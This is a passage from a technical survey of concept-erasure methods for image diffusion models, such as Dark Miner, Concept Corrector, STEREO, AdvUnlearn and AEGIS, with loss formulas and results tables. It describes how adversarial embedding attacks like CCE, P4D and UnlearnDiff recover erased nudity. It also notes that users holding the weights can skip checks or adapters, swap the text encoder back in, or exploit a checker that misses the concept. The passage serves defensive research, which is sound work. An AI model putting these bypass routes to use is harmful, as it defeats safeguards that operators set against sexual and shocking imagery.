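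None of Saha and colleagues' attacks deliberately searches the retained space. The closest is a test with prompts for neighbouring concepts, which recovered nudity in 6.9% of cases. An attacker who knew the retain bank could restrict the search to embeddings whose values lie inside its span, where PARSE is constrained not to change anything. The defender could respond by removing the offending tokens from the bank, but this might also remove harmless content. Alternatively, the defender could abandon a purely linear edit. Saha and colleagues suggest that nonlinear methods may handle concepts that depend on several words together.

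## Loops that detect the concept in images

RECE picks its next target by comparing the old matrices with the new ones, so it finds only embeddings that reproduce the response to the target's name. *Dark Miner* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2024; last revised August 2025) starts from images instead. It collects images that show the target and searches for any embedding that makes the edited model reproduce them, whether or not that embedding corresponds to any words.

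### The worst-prompt argument

Most earlier methods retrain the model on a list of prompts that mention the target, but users also type prompts that aren't on the list. Let $p(c)$ be the probability that a user enters prompt $c$, and $p_\theta(e\mid c)$ the probability that the resulting image contains the target $e$. The quantity to reduce is the total over all possible prompts:

$$p_\theta(e)=\sum_c p(c)\,p_\theta(e\mid c).$$

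Nobody can list every prompt, so Meng and colleagues bound the sum. Call the prompt most likely to produce the target $c_{\max}$. Putting its probability in place of every other prompt's can only make the sum larger, and the weights $p(c)$ add up to 1, so

$$p_\theta(e)\ \le\ p_\theta(e\mid c_{\max})\sum_c p(c)\ =\ p_\theta(e\mid c_{\max}).$$

This suggests a loop that finds the worst prompt, suppresses it, and repeats with whichever prompt is now the worst. The upper bound on the total falls with each round.

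The inequality is correct, but lowering the upper bound doesn't necessarily lower the total. Suppose users enter 10,000 prompts. One obscure phrase produces the target 95% of the time, 200 ordinary prompts produce it 40% of the time, and the other 9,799 never do.

| | Probability under the worst prompt | Expected images of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 95% | 80.95 |
| Obscure phrase fully suppressed | 40% | 80.00 |
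| The same, but the edit raises the 200 prompts to 41% | 41% | 82.00 |
| Search finds one of the 200 prompts and suppresses that instead | 95% | 80.55 |

Suppressing the true worst prompt more than halves the bound but prevents about one image in 81. If the edit has a small side effect on the common prompts, the total rises while the bound falls. The two sides of the bound are equal only when every prompt is equally likely to produce the target. This is far from true of a model that also draws unrelated subjects such as kitchens, although Meng and colleagues call the bound tight.

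The last row of the table shows a separate problem. The bound requires the true worst prompt, but Dark Miner searches by gradient descent, which stops at an embedding that is worse than those immediately around it and may miss a much worse one elsewhere. The embedding it finds is also a list of numbers that no user types, so its $p(c)$ is zero. Suppressing it reduces the total only if the retraining also changes how the model responds to real prompts.

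The argument works better for deliberate attacks, because an attacker who knows the worst prompt will use it every time, which makes the total and the maximum the same. For ordinary use, Dark Miner needs support from experiments showing that the suppression spreads.

### One round of Dark Miner

Before the loop starts, the original model generates a pool of 200 images of the target, using a prompt such as "a church photo". Each round then begins by drawing three images from the pool and looking for an embedding that explains them. A diffusion model gives an image a high probability when it can predict the noise in that image accurately, so the search minimises the denoising error:

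$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mine}}(c)=\mathbb{E}_{x,t,\epsilon}\left[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\|_2^2\right].$$

This is the model's original training loss, used to optimize the embedding instead of the weights, as in PARSE's textual inversion. The search takes 1,000 training epochs. The embedding is 32 tokens long, so it can describe a good deal. With a single token, the loop ended early and left nudity in 19.65% of images, compared with 12.07% with 32 tokens.

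The bound concerns how often a prompt produces the target, but the loss measures how well an embedding accounts for three particular pictures. An embedding could achieve a low loss by capturing the lighting and the pose, so even the embedding that minimizes the loss would not necessarily be $c_{\max}$.

Dark Miner next generates an image from the new embedding and uses CLIP to compare it with the three examples. If the resemblance is too weak, the loop ends. Otherwise it retrains the model so that the embedding behaves like the anchor $c^*$, the prompt "a photo". With $\theta^*$ for the original weights, as before, the suppression loss is

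$$\ell_c=\mathbb{E}\left[\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c^*,t)\|_2^2\right].$$

Training changes only rank-8 LoRA adapters, which are pairs of thin matrices whose product is added to a larger matrix, and keeps the original weights fixed. The adapters are applied to the value matrices of the attention layers, the part of the network that AdaVD also edits. Applying them to the keys or queries gave results about 2% worse.

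Retraining on one embedding can undo the suppression of an earlier one. Dark Miner therefore stores every embedding it has mined. When it retrains, it uses the newest with probability 0.7 and otherwise picks a random one from earlier rounds. Without this pool, the loop for nudity needed 65 rounds instead of 48, and slightly more nudity remained.

To protect everything else, Dark Miner adds three terms, with half the weight of the suppression loss:

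$$\ell_p=\sum_{u\in\{c^*,\;0,\;-c\}}\mathbb{E}\left[\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,u,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,u,t)\|_2^2\right].$$

Meng and colleagues hold the model to its old behaviour on the anchor, on an embedding of zeros and on the mined embedding with its sign flipped. They chose the last two after multiplying embeddings by a factor and running detectors on the resulting images. The target faded as the factor fell from 1 to 0, and was almost absent below 0. The flipped embedding also changes whenever the mined one does, so it covers a variety of harmless points over many rounds.

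| Preservation terms in use | Images with nudity | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 12.07% | 30.00 |
| Without "a photo" | 10.00% | 29.31 |
| Without the zero embedding | 12.51% | 29.92 |
| Without the flipped embedding | 8.24% | 28.73 |

The linearity of the value matrices probably explains much of this pattern. If the embedding goes straight into the cross-attention layers, as the formulas suggest, whatever an adapter adds to the values of $c$ it subtracts from the values of $-c$. Preserving $-c$ therefore works against suppressing $c$, and dropping the $-c$ term gives the most erasure and the most damage. A linear map sends zero to zero before and after any edit, so the zero embedding doesn't constrain the cross-attention adapters. Dropping the zero-embedding term therefore makes hardly any difference.

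None of the three loss terms explicitly preserves neighbouring concepts, such as swimsuits or marble statues when the target is nudity. With UCE, these could be listed in the retain set.

### Results for nudity, objects and styles

For nudity, Meng and colleagues made ten images per I2P prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted an image if NudeNet found any exposed part other than feet. The share of images counted fell from 49.1% to 12.1%. They must have used only some of the I2P prompts, probably the sexual ones. With all 4,703 prompts, 49.1% would be about 23,000 images, each with at least one exposed part, but NudeNet found only 11,287 exposed parts in total. This test was therefore harder than the one behind the I2P counts for RECE.

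The number of exposed body parts fell from 11,287 to 1,266, and more than two thirds of those remaining were armpits and bellies. Excluding armpits, bellies and male chests, the count fell from 4,733 to 195.

The mining step accounts for most of the improvement. When the loop skipped it and retrained on the word "nudity" each time, 41.9% of images still contained nudity. None of the I2P prompts is a mined embedding, yet they produce far less nudity after the model trains on mined embeddings, which is the best evidence that the suppression spreads beyond the embeddings used in training.

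Enlarging the image pool from 20 to 200 images cut the share of outputs containing nudity from 21.45% to 12.07%, but enlarging it to 2,000 lowered the share only to 11.84%. A small pool can lack some kinds of nudity, such as male genitals, so the search never covers them. Most of the 2,000-image pool goes unused, because 48 rounds of three images draw at most 144. Pools of 200 made with other random seeds gave almost the same result, between 12.04% and 12.38%. However, the original model generated all of these pools from one short prompt, so they may all lack the same kinds of nudity.

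For objects and styles, ChatGPT wrote 100 captions per target, each containing the target's name. The next table gives the percentage of images in which a detector found the target. The attacks are the ones used against PARSE and RECE.

| Target | Ordinary prompts, before | Ordinary prompts, after | CCE | P4D | UnlearnDiff | Ring-A-Bell | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 49.1 | 12.1 | 27.7 | 14.0 | 18.0 | 26.2 | 30.0 |
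| Church | 85.8 | 26.2 | 29.1 | 49.0 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 30.6 |
| French horn | 99.9 | 18.0 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 0.0 | 18.3 | 30.6 |
| Van Gogh | 98.5 | 4.4 | 16.0 | 9.0 | 35.0 | 8.8 | 30.7 |
| Crayon style | 95.6 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 39.0 | 0.3 | 30.0 |

On ordinary prompts, Dark Miner erases churches only slightly better than UCE. A quarter of its images still show a church when the caption asks for one, compared with 29.1% for UCE. The difference is larger under the CCE attack, which recovered churches in 86.4% of images from the UCE model and 29.1% from Dark Miner's. Dark Miner removed Van Gogh's style more completely than it removed churches, but in that test CLIP both decided when the loop ended and graded the results, so an image that fools CLIP would pass both checks.

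The CCE column also shows that Dark Miner's search hadn't found the worst case. CCE searches in a similar way, but Meng and colleagues gave it the 1,000 images about which the detector was most confident. For nudity, the loop had stopped because its search no longer found a working embedding, but CCE then found embeddings that produced nudity in 27.7% of images. The probability under the worst embedding must be at least that high, so the bound can't guarantee a rate as low as the 12.1% already measured on ordinary prompts.

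The zero success rates under UnlearnDiff make the erasure look stronger than it is. The attack starts from captions containing "church", which already produce a church 26.2% of the time, so an attack that never succeeds does worse than the unchanged captions. Meng and colleagues examined a few prompts and found that the attack's loss kept falling even when the attack failed. They suspect this is because the attack optimises its prompts on noisy copies of target images that the original model generated, whereas the edited model later generates from pure noise.

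Dark Miner's baselines are weaker than they might be. ESD removed only 8% of the exposed parts in this comparison, but 81% in Gong and colleagues' test of ESD-u, so this was probably another variant or setting. The comparison also leaves out RECE and every other loop. Of the methods included, SalUn, which retrains the weights most sensitive to the target, came closest to Dark Miner on nudity. It left nudity in 15.5% of images, but its FID doubled from 21.1 to 42.2, whereas Dark Miner's was 21.7.

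Measured by FID against real photographs, Dark Miner's images remain about as lifelike as before, but they follow their captions less closely. The unedited model has a CLIP score of 31.5. Dark Miner lowers it by 1.5 points when erasing nudity, 0.9 for churches and 0.8 for Van Gogh, while UCE lowers it by at most 0.2 on the same targets. Some of this loss seems avoidable. With "a happy photo" as the anchor, the model edited to remove nudity scored 30.87 and still produced nudity in only 12.36% of images.

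The loop is also slower than RECE, which takes seconds, and PARSE, which takes minutes. Its 48 rounds for nudity took 59.3 hours on one A100 graphics card, or about 75 minutes per round.

### Concept Corrector: checking an image while it forms

Dark Miner has to find dangerous embeddings before anyone uses them. *Concept Corrector* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a later method from the same research group, needs no such search. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and inspects each image during generation, so it can detect a nude figure whatever prompt led to it.

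A half-finished image $x_t$ is mostly noise, but subtracting all of the predicted noise at once, instead of a little, gives a preview of the finished picture:

$$\hat{x}_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\tilde\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},$$

where $\tilde\epsilon$ is the guided noise prediction and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a known number that says how much of the image survives at step $t$. Bodies and birds are recognisable in these previews early on, and brushwork comes later. Concept Corrector therefore checks twice in a run of 50 steps, after 10 and after 30. At each check a vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and answers in text, gives a yes or no for every target on a list.

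If the answer is no, generation carries on as usual. If it is yes, the remaining steps use a modified cross-attention that mixes in an anchor, such as "Covered from neck to toe in clothing" for nudity:

$$\text{output}=(1-M)\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^T}{\sqrt d}\right)v+M\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\gamma_t\frac{qk_n^T}{\sqrt d}\right)v_n .$$

The key $k$ and value $v$ come from the user's prompt, and $k_n$ and $v_n$ come from the anchor. After the first check, the mask $M$ covers only the regions whose queries best match the target's name. After the second, it covers the whole image, because little time is left and a painter's style appears throughout the image. The factor $\gamma_t$, which is below 1, flattens the attention weights. Without it, the marker at the start of every prompt can take most of the attention, and the anchor has little effect. Setting the factor to 1 raised nudity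 from 4% to 14%.

A check has to come late enough for nudity to be visible but early enough to leave steps for repainting the figure. With a single check at the very start, 58% of images still contained nudity, compared with 12% to 13.5% for one check after 10 steps, depending on the mask, and more than 50% for one after 40 steps. Checking after both 10 and 40 steps left 4%. When Meng and colleagues kept the checks but switched to negative guidance after a detection, 48.5% of images contained nudity, because pushing away from a concept does little once the body is already in the picture.

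The tests of Concept Corrector covered six targets on Stable Diffusion 2.1. For nudity and shocking images, they used the I2P prompts that the detectors rated highest. RECE, shown for comparison, used a separately edited model for each target, whereas Concept Corrector handled all six at once.

| Target, % of images | No edit | RECE | Concept Corrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 61.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
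| Shocking content | 95.0 | 67.5 | 37.0 |
| Bird | 89.5 | 55.0 | 3.5 |
| Couch | 92.5 | 52.0 | 4.5 |
| Van Gogh | 99.5 | 39.0 | 2.0 |
| Monet | 99.0 | 59.0 | 3.5 |

RECE does slightly better than Concept Corrector on nudity, the target its designers spent the most rounds on, and much worse on everything else. "Shocking" is the hardest target for Concept Corrector, probably because the term is so vague that the vision-language model and the grading detector can easily disagree about what counts. Using the grading detectors for the checks as well lowered the figure from 37% to 24.5%. Disagreement can't explain the remaining 24.5%, because the same detectors did both the checking and the grading.

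Under the Ring-A-Bell attack, Concept Corrector let through nudity in 5% of cases and birds in 1%. MMA-Diffusion, an attack that also manipulates an input image, succeeded in 19.3% of cases. Neither attack is designed to fool the checker, which would be the obvious weak point because an image passes both checks if the vision-language model fails to detect the concept in it.

The CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 31.73 to 30.81, although the captions mentioned none of the six targets. The method changes no weights and intervenes only after a detection, so the loss must come from images in which the checker reported a target anyway, either by mistake or because one appeared unprompted, like a couch in a living room. The list for shocking content was also broad, and included "surprising face" and "unusual body".

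Gong (2026; not the Gong who developed RECE), in *Dynamic Eraser for Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, describes uncontrolled over-correction as a common fault of methods that alter image features during generation. Concept Corrector cannot return to normal generation, because it keeps using the anchor until the image is finished. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) reassesses the image at each denoising step, then either suppresses the target, makes a limited correction where the unsafe evidence overlaps with harmless parts of the prompt, or returns to normal generation.

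### ABCDE: deciding whether removal is called for

All of these methods treat the target as unwanted wherever it appears. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *ABCDE*, argue that whether to remove a concept is a separate question from how to remove it, and that the answer to the first should depend on context. An operator might want to block new pictures in a living painter's style but allow a picture of a classroom where that painter's work hangs on the wall.

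Their system first infers from the prompt whether the context calls for removing the concept. If it does, the system slightly revises the prompt, generates an image, inspects it and revises the prompt again based on what it finds. Unlike Concept Corrector, which repairs an image partway through generation, this loop inspects finished images and changes only the prompt, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

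To test how well a system decides when to remove a concept, Liu and Zhang built the Context-Aware Erasure Benchmark, with 500 prompts covering ten kinds of object and 100 covering five artists' styles. Each concept appears both in contexts where it should be removed and in contexts where it should stay. The benchmark can therefore measure precision (the share of a system's removals that were correct) as well as recall (the share of the necessary removals that it made). Most erasure tests measure only something like recall. If half the prompts call for removal, a method that always removes the concept has perfect recall but 50% precision.

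ABCDE has much higher precision than methods that always remove the target, and Liu and Zhang describe its recall as strong. Some advantage in precision is expected, because a method that ignores context can't do well on prompts that differ only in context. The benchmark also leaves out the cases where context is hardest to judge, such as nudity in a medical drawing or violence in a news picture. The system infers intent from the user's wording, so someone who wants a forbidden image can disguise that intent by describing an acceptable setting, such as a classroom.

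### When users hold the weights

Concept Corrector and ABCDE wrap code around an unedited model. A user with a copy of the model can run it without that code, and the target concept then appears again at its original rate, which is 61.5% for Concept Corrector's nudity prompts. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) raises this objection to generation-time methods in general, and Meng and colleagues concede it for Concept Corrector.

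Dark Miner's erasure is harder to bypass, provided the publisher merges the LoRA adapters into the model's weights. LoRA adapters often come as a separate file, which a user could choose not to load. After merging, recovering the target takes some work. A user who holds the weights can try attacks that need gradients (CCE, P4D and UnlearnDiff) or train the model further. *Erased but Recoverable* criticises the field for paying little attention to whether an erasure survives further training.

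If the model stays on a company's servers, users can't remove Concept Corrector's checks or compute gradients through the model. To add a target, the operator only has to add a line to the question and name an anchor, without repeating 59 hours of training. Mistakes are just as easy to reverse. The model also keeps everything it learned in training.

On an A100, Concept Corrector increases the time per image from 2.81 seconds to 8.48, mostly because of the vision-language model. After about 38,000 images, the added time equals the computing time of Dark Miner's training for nudity. Small dedicated detectors reduce the time per image to 4.26 seconds, so the added time doesn't reach that total until roughly 147,000 images, but the operator then needs a detector for each target. Meng and colleagues plan to combine the checks with selective changes to the weights, so that some protection remains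 when a user removes the code for the checks.

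## Loops built on adversarial training

Dark Miner alternates between searching for an embedding that revives the target concept and training the model to ignore that embedding. This is a form of adversarial training, which researchers first developed to make image classifiers harder to fool. In that setting, one step searches for a small change to a photograph that makes the classifier err, the next trains the classifier on the altered photograph, and the two steps repeat. Several groups have built erasure loops in the same way, with the attack as a step in training. Outside attacks such as P4D and CCE only test the finished model.

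### The two-player problem

Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *STEREO*, write the ideal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_u\ \Pr\big[\text{the image generated from } u \text{ contains the target}\big].$$

Here $u$ is any prompt or text embedding, and the probability is over the random noise from which generation starts. The inner optimization holds the weights $\theta$ fixed and finds the input that most reliably produces the target. The outer optimization finds weights for which even that input fails to produce it. Dark Miner's bound also concerned this worst case.

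Calculating this probability would mean generating and checking many images for every candidate input, so in practice both players work with noise predictions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, set this out on two levels. With $c$ for the target's embedding and $c'$ for the residual embedding that the search returns, the problem is

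$$\min_\theta\ \ell_{\text{erase}}(\theta,c')\qquad\text{where}\qquad c'=\arg\min_{u\ \text{near}\ c}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,u,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t)\|_2^2\right].$$

The lower level searches for an input $c'$ that makes the edited model predict the same noise as the original model, $\theta^*$, predicted for the target. The search may change only a few tokens or move their embeddings only slightly. The upper level then changes the weights, usually with the ESD loss, so that $c'$ no longer produces that prediction.

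In a strict min-max problem, the defender minimises exactly what the attacker maximises. The two-level version drops that requirement, which suits erasure because imitating the original model and moving away from the concept are not exact opposites. Both versions assume the inner search succeeds. If it returns a weak embedding, the outer step defends against that attack but not stronger ones.

### Receler, RACE and AdvUnlearn

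*Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the original weights unchanged and inserts a small module, called an eraser, after each cross-attention layer. Each eraser's output is added to the output of its layer. Together the erasers amount to 0.37% of the U-Net's parameters. UCE and RECE change how the layers process the text, whereas an eraser modifies the visual features the layers produce. It can therefore learn to remove a jeep when the target is "car", even if the prompt never uses the word "car".

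The search appends a learned embedding to the target concept's embedding and adjusts the appended part until the edited model imitates the original. The erasers then train against the combined embedding with the ESD loss, and the two steps alternate.

To protect everything else, Huang and colleagues confine each edit to the part of the image where the concept appears. They take the cross-attention maps for the target's name and build a mask $M$, which is 1 where the attention exceeds a threshold and 0 elsewhere. With $o_l$ for the output of the eraser in layer $l$, and $L$ layers in all, a second loss penalises anything the erasers do outside the mask:

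$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\|o_l\odot(1-M)\|^2 .$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The main test erased ten everyday classes, such as airplanes and dogs, with one model for each. ChatGPT wrote 50 paraphrases per class, some of which never name it (one describes a stealth bomber over a desert). On these prompts an object detector still found the target in 17.6% of images, compared with 39.9% for ESD and 42.4% for UCE. The average hides a weak spot, because cars survived in 62% of images. By removing one component at a time, Huang and colleagues showed how much each contributes:

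| Version | Target found, paraphrased prompts (%) | Other classes found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model trained with the ESD loss | 39.4 | 75.2 |
| Erasers only | 34.9 | 77.4 |
| Erasers and mask | 26.3 | 79.8 |
| Erasers and learned prompts | 20.9 | 76.2 |
| Erasers, mask and learned prompts | 17.6 | 82.1 |

The learned prompts improve erasure the most, but without the mask they slightly harm the other classes. Surprisingly, the mask also improves erasure. This may be because it makes the erasers respond to the object in the picture, whereas without it they could lower the loss by shifting the whole image.

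Under the P4D attack, Receler still produced nudity in 31.2% of cases, compared with 54.3% for ESD. Receler's erasers are separate modules that Huang and colleagues switch on and combine as needed. This is a drawback for a publisher who releases the weights, since a user can leave the erasers out.

RACE, which Kim, Min and Yang introduced in *R.A.C.E*, is designed for speed. A full search measures the denoising error at many time steps and with many noise samples, and each measurement requires a pass through the U-Net. RACE draws one time step and one noise sample, then reuses them throughout the search.

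RACE resists attack better than ESD, but it reduces image quality. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports that UnlearnDiff recovered nudity from RACE in 47% of cases and from ESD in 80%. For churches the figures were 38% and 68%. FID on everyday captions rose from 14.05 for the unedited model to 16.05 after erasing nudity, 19.03 after churches and 26.13 after garbage trucks. Srivatsan and colleagues criticise the loops of this period for protecting other content weakly or not at all.

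Zhang and colleagues ran into the same problem when they developed AdvUnlearn. They first combined ESD with an adversarial search and added nothing else. For nudity, UnlearnDiff's success rate fell from 73.2% to 43.5%, but FID rose from 18.2 to 26.5. ESD's loss only concerns the target, and training it against ever stronger inputs leaves other images with no protection. AdvUnlearn therefore adds the standard retain term:

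$$\ell_{\text{erase}}(\theta,c')=\mathcal{L}_{ESD}(\theta,c')+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The weight $\gamma$ sets how much the retained prompts count. The idea of using them also comes from work on classifiers, where extra unlabelled images help a model stay accurate while it becomes harder to fool.

The other change is to train the text encoder instead of the U-Net, which Zhang and colleagues found gave a better balance between resistance and image quality. The edited encoder also works in other diffusion models that share the original encoder, so a publisher can erase a concept from several models at once.

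AdvUnlearn edits only the text encoder, so the U-Net still contains everything it learned about the target. CLIP's original text encoder is public, and a user with the weights could swap it back in. Even without a swap, any text encoder output that used to produce nudity still does, so an attacker only needs an input that makes the edited encoder produce such an output. AdvUnlearn searches near the target's name and may miss inputs further away. Attacks that optimise an embedding freely, such as CCE, can search for those inputs.

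### STEREO: search repeatedly, erase once

Every loop up to this point returns the model that took part in the search. STEREO throws that model away. Its first stage, which Srivatsan and colleagues call "search thoroughly enough", uses adversarial training only to collect residual embeddings:

1. Train the current model away from the target with a loss similar to ESD's. A frozen copy of the current model supplies the training target.
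2. Freeze the edited model and run textual inversion on it to find a residual embedding, using images of the target that the original model generated beforehand.
3. Add the embedding to the collection, include it in the next erasure, and repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

Each erasure blocks the known ways of producing the concept, so the next search has to find a new one. Erasing a list of synonyms is a poor substitute for this search. When Srivatsan and colleagues erased "church" along with its synonyms, ordinary prompts stopped producing churches, but the CCE attack brought them back.

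At the end of this stage the model resists attacks very well, but Srivatsan and colleagues report that the repeated erasure has greatly degraded its other images. The loop's design makes this likely, because each round's frozen copy comes from the previous round and already contains the damage done up to then. Training towards that copy's predictions preserves the damage and adds more, and nothing in the loop pulls the model back towards the original.

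The second stage, "robustly erase once", returns to the original weights and trains them once against the whole collection. The search can damage the intermediate models as much as necessary, because nobody will use them. The final model is damaged only by this one erasure, which starts from a model that still draws everything else correctly.

One erasure can still do harm if its loss is poorly chosen. Putting the collected embeddings into the ESD loss, which only pushes away from them, damaged other images. Pulling every embedding towards a harmless concept, without a push away from the target, left the model easier to attack. STEREO combines the two using a general rule for mixing prompts. If $n_0$ is the noise prediction without a prompt and $n_j$ the prediction with prompt $j$, the mixture is

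$$n_0+\sum_j\eta_j\,[n_j-n_0].$$

A positive $\eta_j$ moves the image towards prompt $j$ and a negative one moves it away. The anchor gets a positive weight and the residual embeddings get negative ones, which steers the edited model towards harmless content when it is prompted with the target concept. The method doesn't need a retain set.

STEREO assumes that the embeddings it finds represent the target concept in the original model. Textual inversion tuned each embedding to a model already altered by erasure, so it may represent something slightly different in the original. If so, the final training would push the model away from some content that has little to do with the target. The finished model also differs from all the first-stage models, and STEREO doesn't search it for weaknesses that the last erasure may have introduced.

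Independent tests suggest that the approach works. *SuMa* (2025) reports that STEREO withstands the CCE attack when the erased concept is a garbage truck and RACE does not, but that STEREO lowers image quality. In the newest comparison, CCE's success rate against STEREO for nudity is 4.21%, while FID rises from 14.13 to 15.70 and the CLIP score falls from 31.33 to 30.23. FID and the CLIP score are averaged over everyday captions, so most damage to neighbouring concepts would not show up in them.

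### S-GRACE: better embeddings from one sample

Yin and colleagues tested the quality of the search on three models from which ESD had only partly erased Van Gogh, nudity or churches. They ran ten optimisation steps with different amounts of sampling, generated images from the resulting embeddings, and used CLIP to measure how well the images showed the target.

| Search | Samples over ten steps | Average CLIP score |
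|---|---|---|
| Ten samples at every step | 100 | 26.22 |
| One new sample at every step, as in AdvUnlearn | 10 | 24.97 |
| One sample throughout, as in RACE | 1 | 23.79 |
| One sample throughout, with S-GRACE's extra term | 1 | 24.73 |

The cheap searches do find worse embeddings. Their method, S-GRACE, keeps RACE's single sample but adds a term to the search. With $n$ for the noise that went into the sample and $T$ for the original text encoder, the search minimises

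$$\|n-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c',t)\|^2+\lambda\,\big[1-\mathrm{sim}\big(T(c),T(c')\big)\big],$$

where sim is cosine similarity. The first term is the usual denoising error, and the second keeps the embedding close in meaning to the target.

RACE has a lower CLIP score than AdvUnlearn, and S-GRACE's extra term closes nearly all of that gap. However, this measure favours S-GRACE because the extra term optimises agreement with a CLIP encoder. Yin and colleagues also compared the images with those from the full search. In that comparison, the extra term raised the average only from 0.606 to 0.614, while AdvUnlearn's sampling reached 0.644.

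The extra term has a much clearer effect on erasure. Without it ($\lambda=0$), UnlearnDiff recovered nudity in 73.9% of cases, compared with 12.7% at $\lambda=0.1$. At $\lambda=0.5$ the figure rose to 37.3%, probably because the search then stays so close to the target's name that it finds little else.

For the erasure itself, S-GRACE trains the text encoder, as AdvUnlearn does. If $T_\theta$ is the encoder under training and $r$ a prompt from the retain set, the loss averages these terms over all residual embeddings and retained prompts:

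$$\big[1+\mathrm{sim}(T(c),T_\theta(c'))\big]+\alpha\big[1-\mathrm{sim}(T(c'),T_\theta(c'))\big]+\beta\,\|T(r)-T_\theta(r)\|^2 .$$

The first term pushes the residual embedding's new encoding away from the target's old one. The second pulls it back towards its own old encoding, which closely resembles the target's. Training settles on a compromise near the target but distinct from it, which replaces a hand-picked anchor. The third term protects 16 retained prompts, which GPT-4 supplies when asked for keywords that often appear alongside the target but are unrelated to it.

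Both forms of protection are necessary. When either $\alpha$ or $\beta$ was zero, the attack never succeeded, but the CLIP score fell from about 29 to 16 and FID rose to around 90. An attack success rate means little without a measure of what the model can still generate, because a model that can't produce coherent images can't produce nudity either.

S-GRACE runs four rounds in four minutes. Averaged across ordinary prompts and the P4D, Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiff attacks, it still generated nudity 8.8% of the time, compared with 16.4% for AdvUnlearn and 18.0% for STEREO. Its CLIP score of 29.44 is lower than STEREO's 30.23, but its FID is slightly better. S-GRACE was less effective on vaguer concepts, with UnlearnDiff still succeeding in 37.6% of cases for violence and 73.5% for illegal activity.

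Yin and colleagues acknowledge that S-GRACE remains vulnerable to CCE. This fits the explanation for AdvUnlearn, since S-GRACE also edits only the text encoder and keeps its search close to the target's meaning.

### AEGIS: a better point to push away from

In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) criticize ESD for pushing the model away from its response to a single word, because they doubt that one word can represent a whole concept. To test this, they compared the noise predictions for "nudity" with those for "naked", "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". The predictions for "nudity" and "naked" were similar, and the other three were much further away. After ESD erased "nudity", the predictions for "nudity" and "naked" had changed a good deal, but the other three had hardly changed.

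AEGIS replaces the word with a learned embedding. The search adjusts an embedding $a$ to bring two distances down together:

$$\|\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,a,t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\|^2+\|\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,a,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t)\|^2 .$$

The original model's response to $a$ should thus resemble both its own response to "nudity" and the edited model's current response. The ESD loss then pushes away from $a$ instead of from the word. Like AdvUnlearn, AEGIS also learns an adversarial input, so the loop updates two embeddings. Li and colleagues interpret $a$ as the semantic centre of the words for nudity. This is a hypothesis, but the results show that $a$ works better than the word. Replacing "nudity" with $a$ cut UnlearnDiff's success rate from 76.1% to 26.1% in plain ESD and from 64.8% to 5.6% in AdvUnlearn.

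To protect other content without a retain set, AEGIS tries to keep the weights close to their original values. Let $d=\theta-\theta^*$ be the distance travelled so far, as a vector, and let $g$ be the gradient of the erasure loss. A training step goes in the direction $-g$, so it leads further away from the original weights whenever $g\cdot d$ is negative. In that case, AEGIS uses a corrected gradient:

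$$\hat g=g-\omega\,\frac{g\cdot d}{\|d\|^2}\,d .$$

The correction removes the whole outward part of the step when $\omega=1$, so the model can only move sideways, and leaves the step unchanged when $\omega=0$. The model must first move away from its original weights to erase anything, so $\omega$ starts small and adapts during training. Li and colleagues prove that the correction doesn't prevent the erasure loss from reaching a minimum, but the proof assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. Closeness to the original weights is also only a proxy for preserving other concepts, because a small change in the wrong place could still ruin a neighbouring one.

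On nudity, the P4D attack succeeded against AEGIS in 12.1% of cases, UnlearnDiff in 8.5% and Ring-A-Bell in 3.5%. Against STEREO, the same attacks succeeded in 45.8%, 14.1% and 7.0% of cases. SalUn came closest to AEGIS under P4D and UnlearnDiff, but its FID was 33.6, compared with 17.4 for AEGIS and 16.7 for the unedited model. AdvUnlearn with the learned embedding did slightly better than the complete AEGIS under UnlearnDiff (5.6% against 8.5%), so protecting the weights probably reduces resistance somewhat.

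AdvUnlearn scores 64.8% under UnlearnDiff in the comparison, far worse than in other papers. Li and colleagues trained every method on the U-Net to make the comparison even, which removed AdvUnlearn's main design choice, training the text encoder. The figure is therefore weak evidence about AdvUnlearn as designed, although it does support that choice.

### BARRIER: similar resistance without a search

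The most useful comparison of these methods comes from *BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a method with no adversarial training. The comparison follows STEREO's test procedure for nudity. Except for FID and CLIP score, the numbers in the table are percentages of prompts that produced nudity. MACE is an erasure method that uses LoRA adapters.

| Model | Ordinary prompts | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | CCE | CLIP score | FID |
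|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 74.73 | 90.52 | 90.27 | 94.73 | 31.33 | 14.13 |
| ESD | 3.15 | 35.79 | 43.15 | 86.31 | 31.32 | 14.49 |
| UCE | 20.00 | 35.78 | 70.52 | 70.52 | 31.32 | 14.49 |
| MACE | 6.31 | 5.26 | 41.93 | 66.31 | 29.41 | 13.42 |
| RECE | 4.21 | 9.47 | 53.08 | 46.31 | 30.94 | 14.90 |
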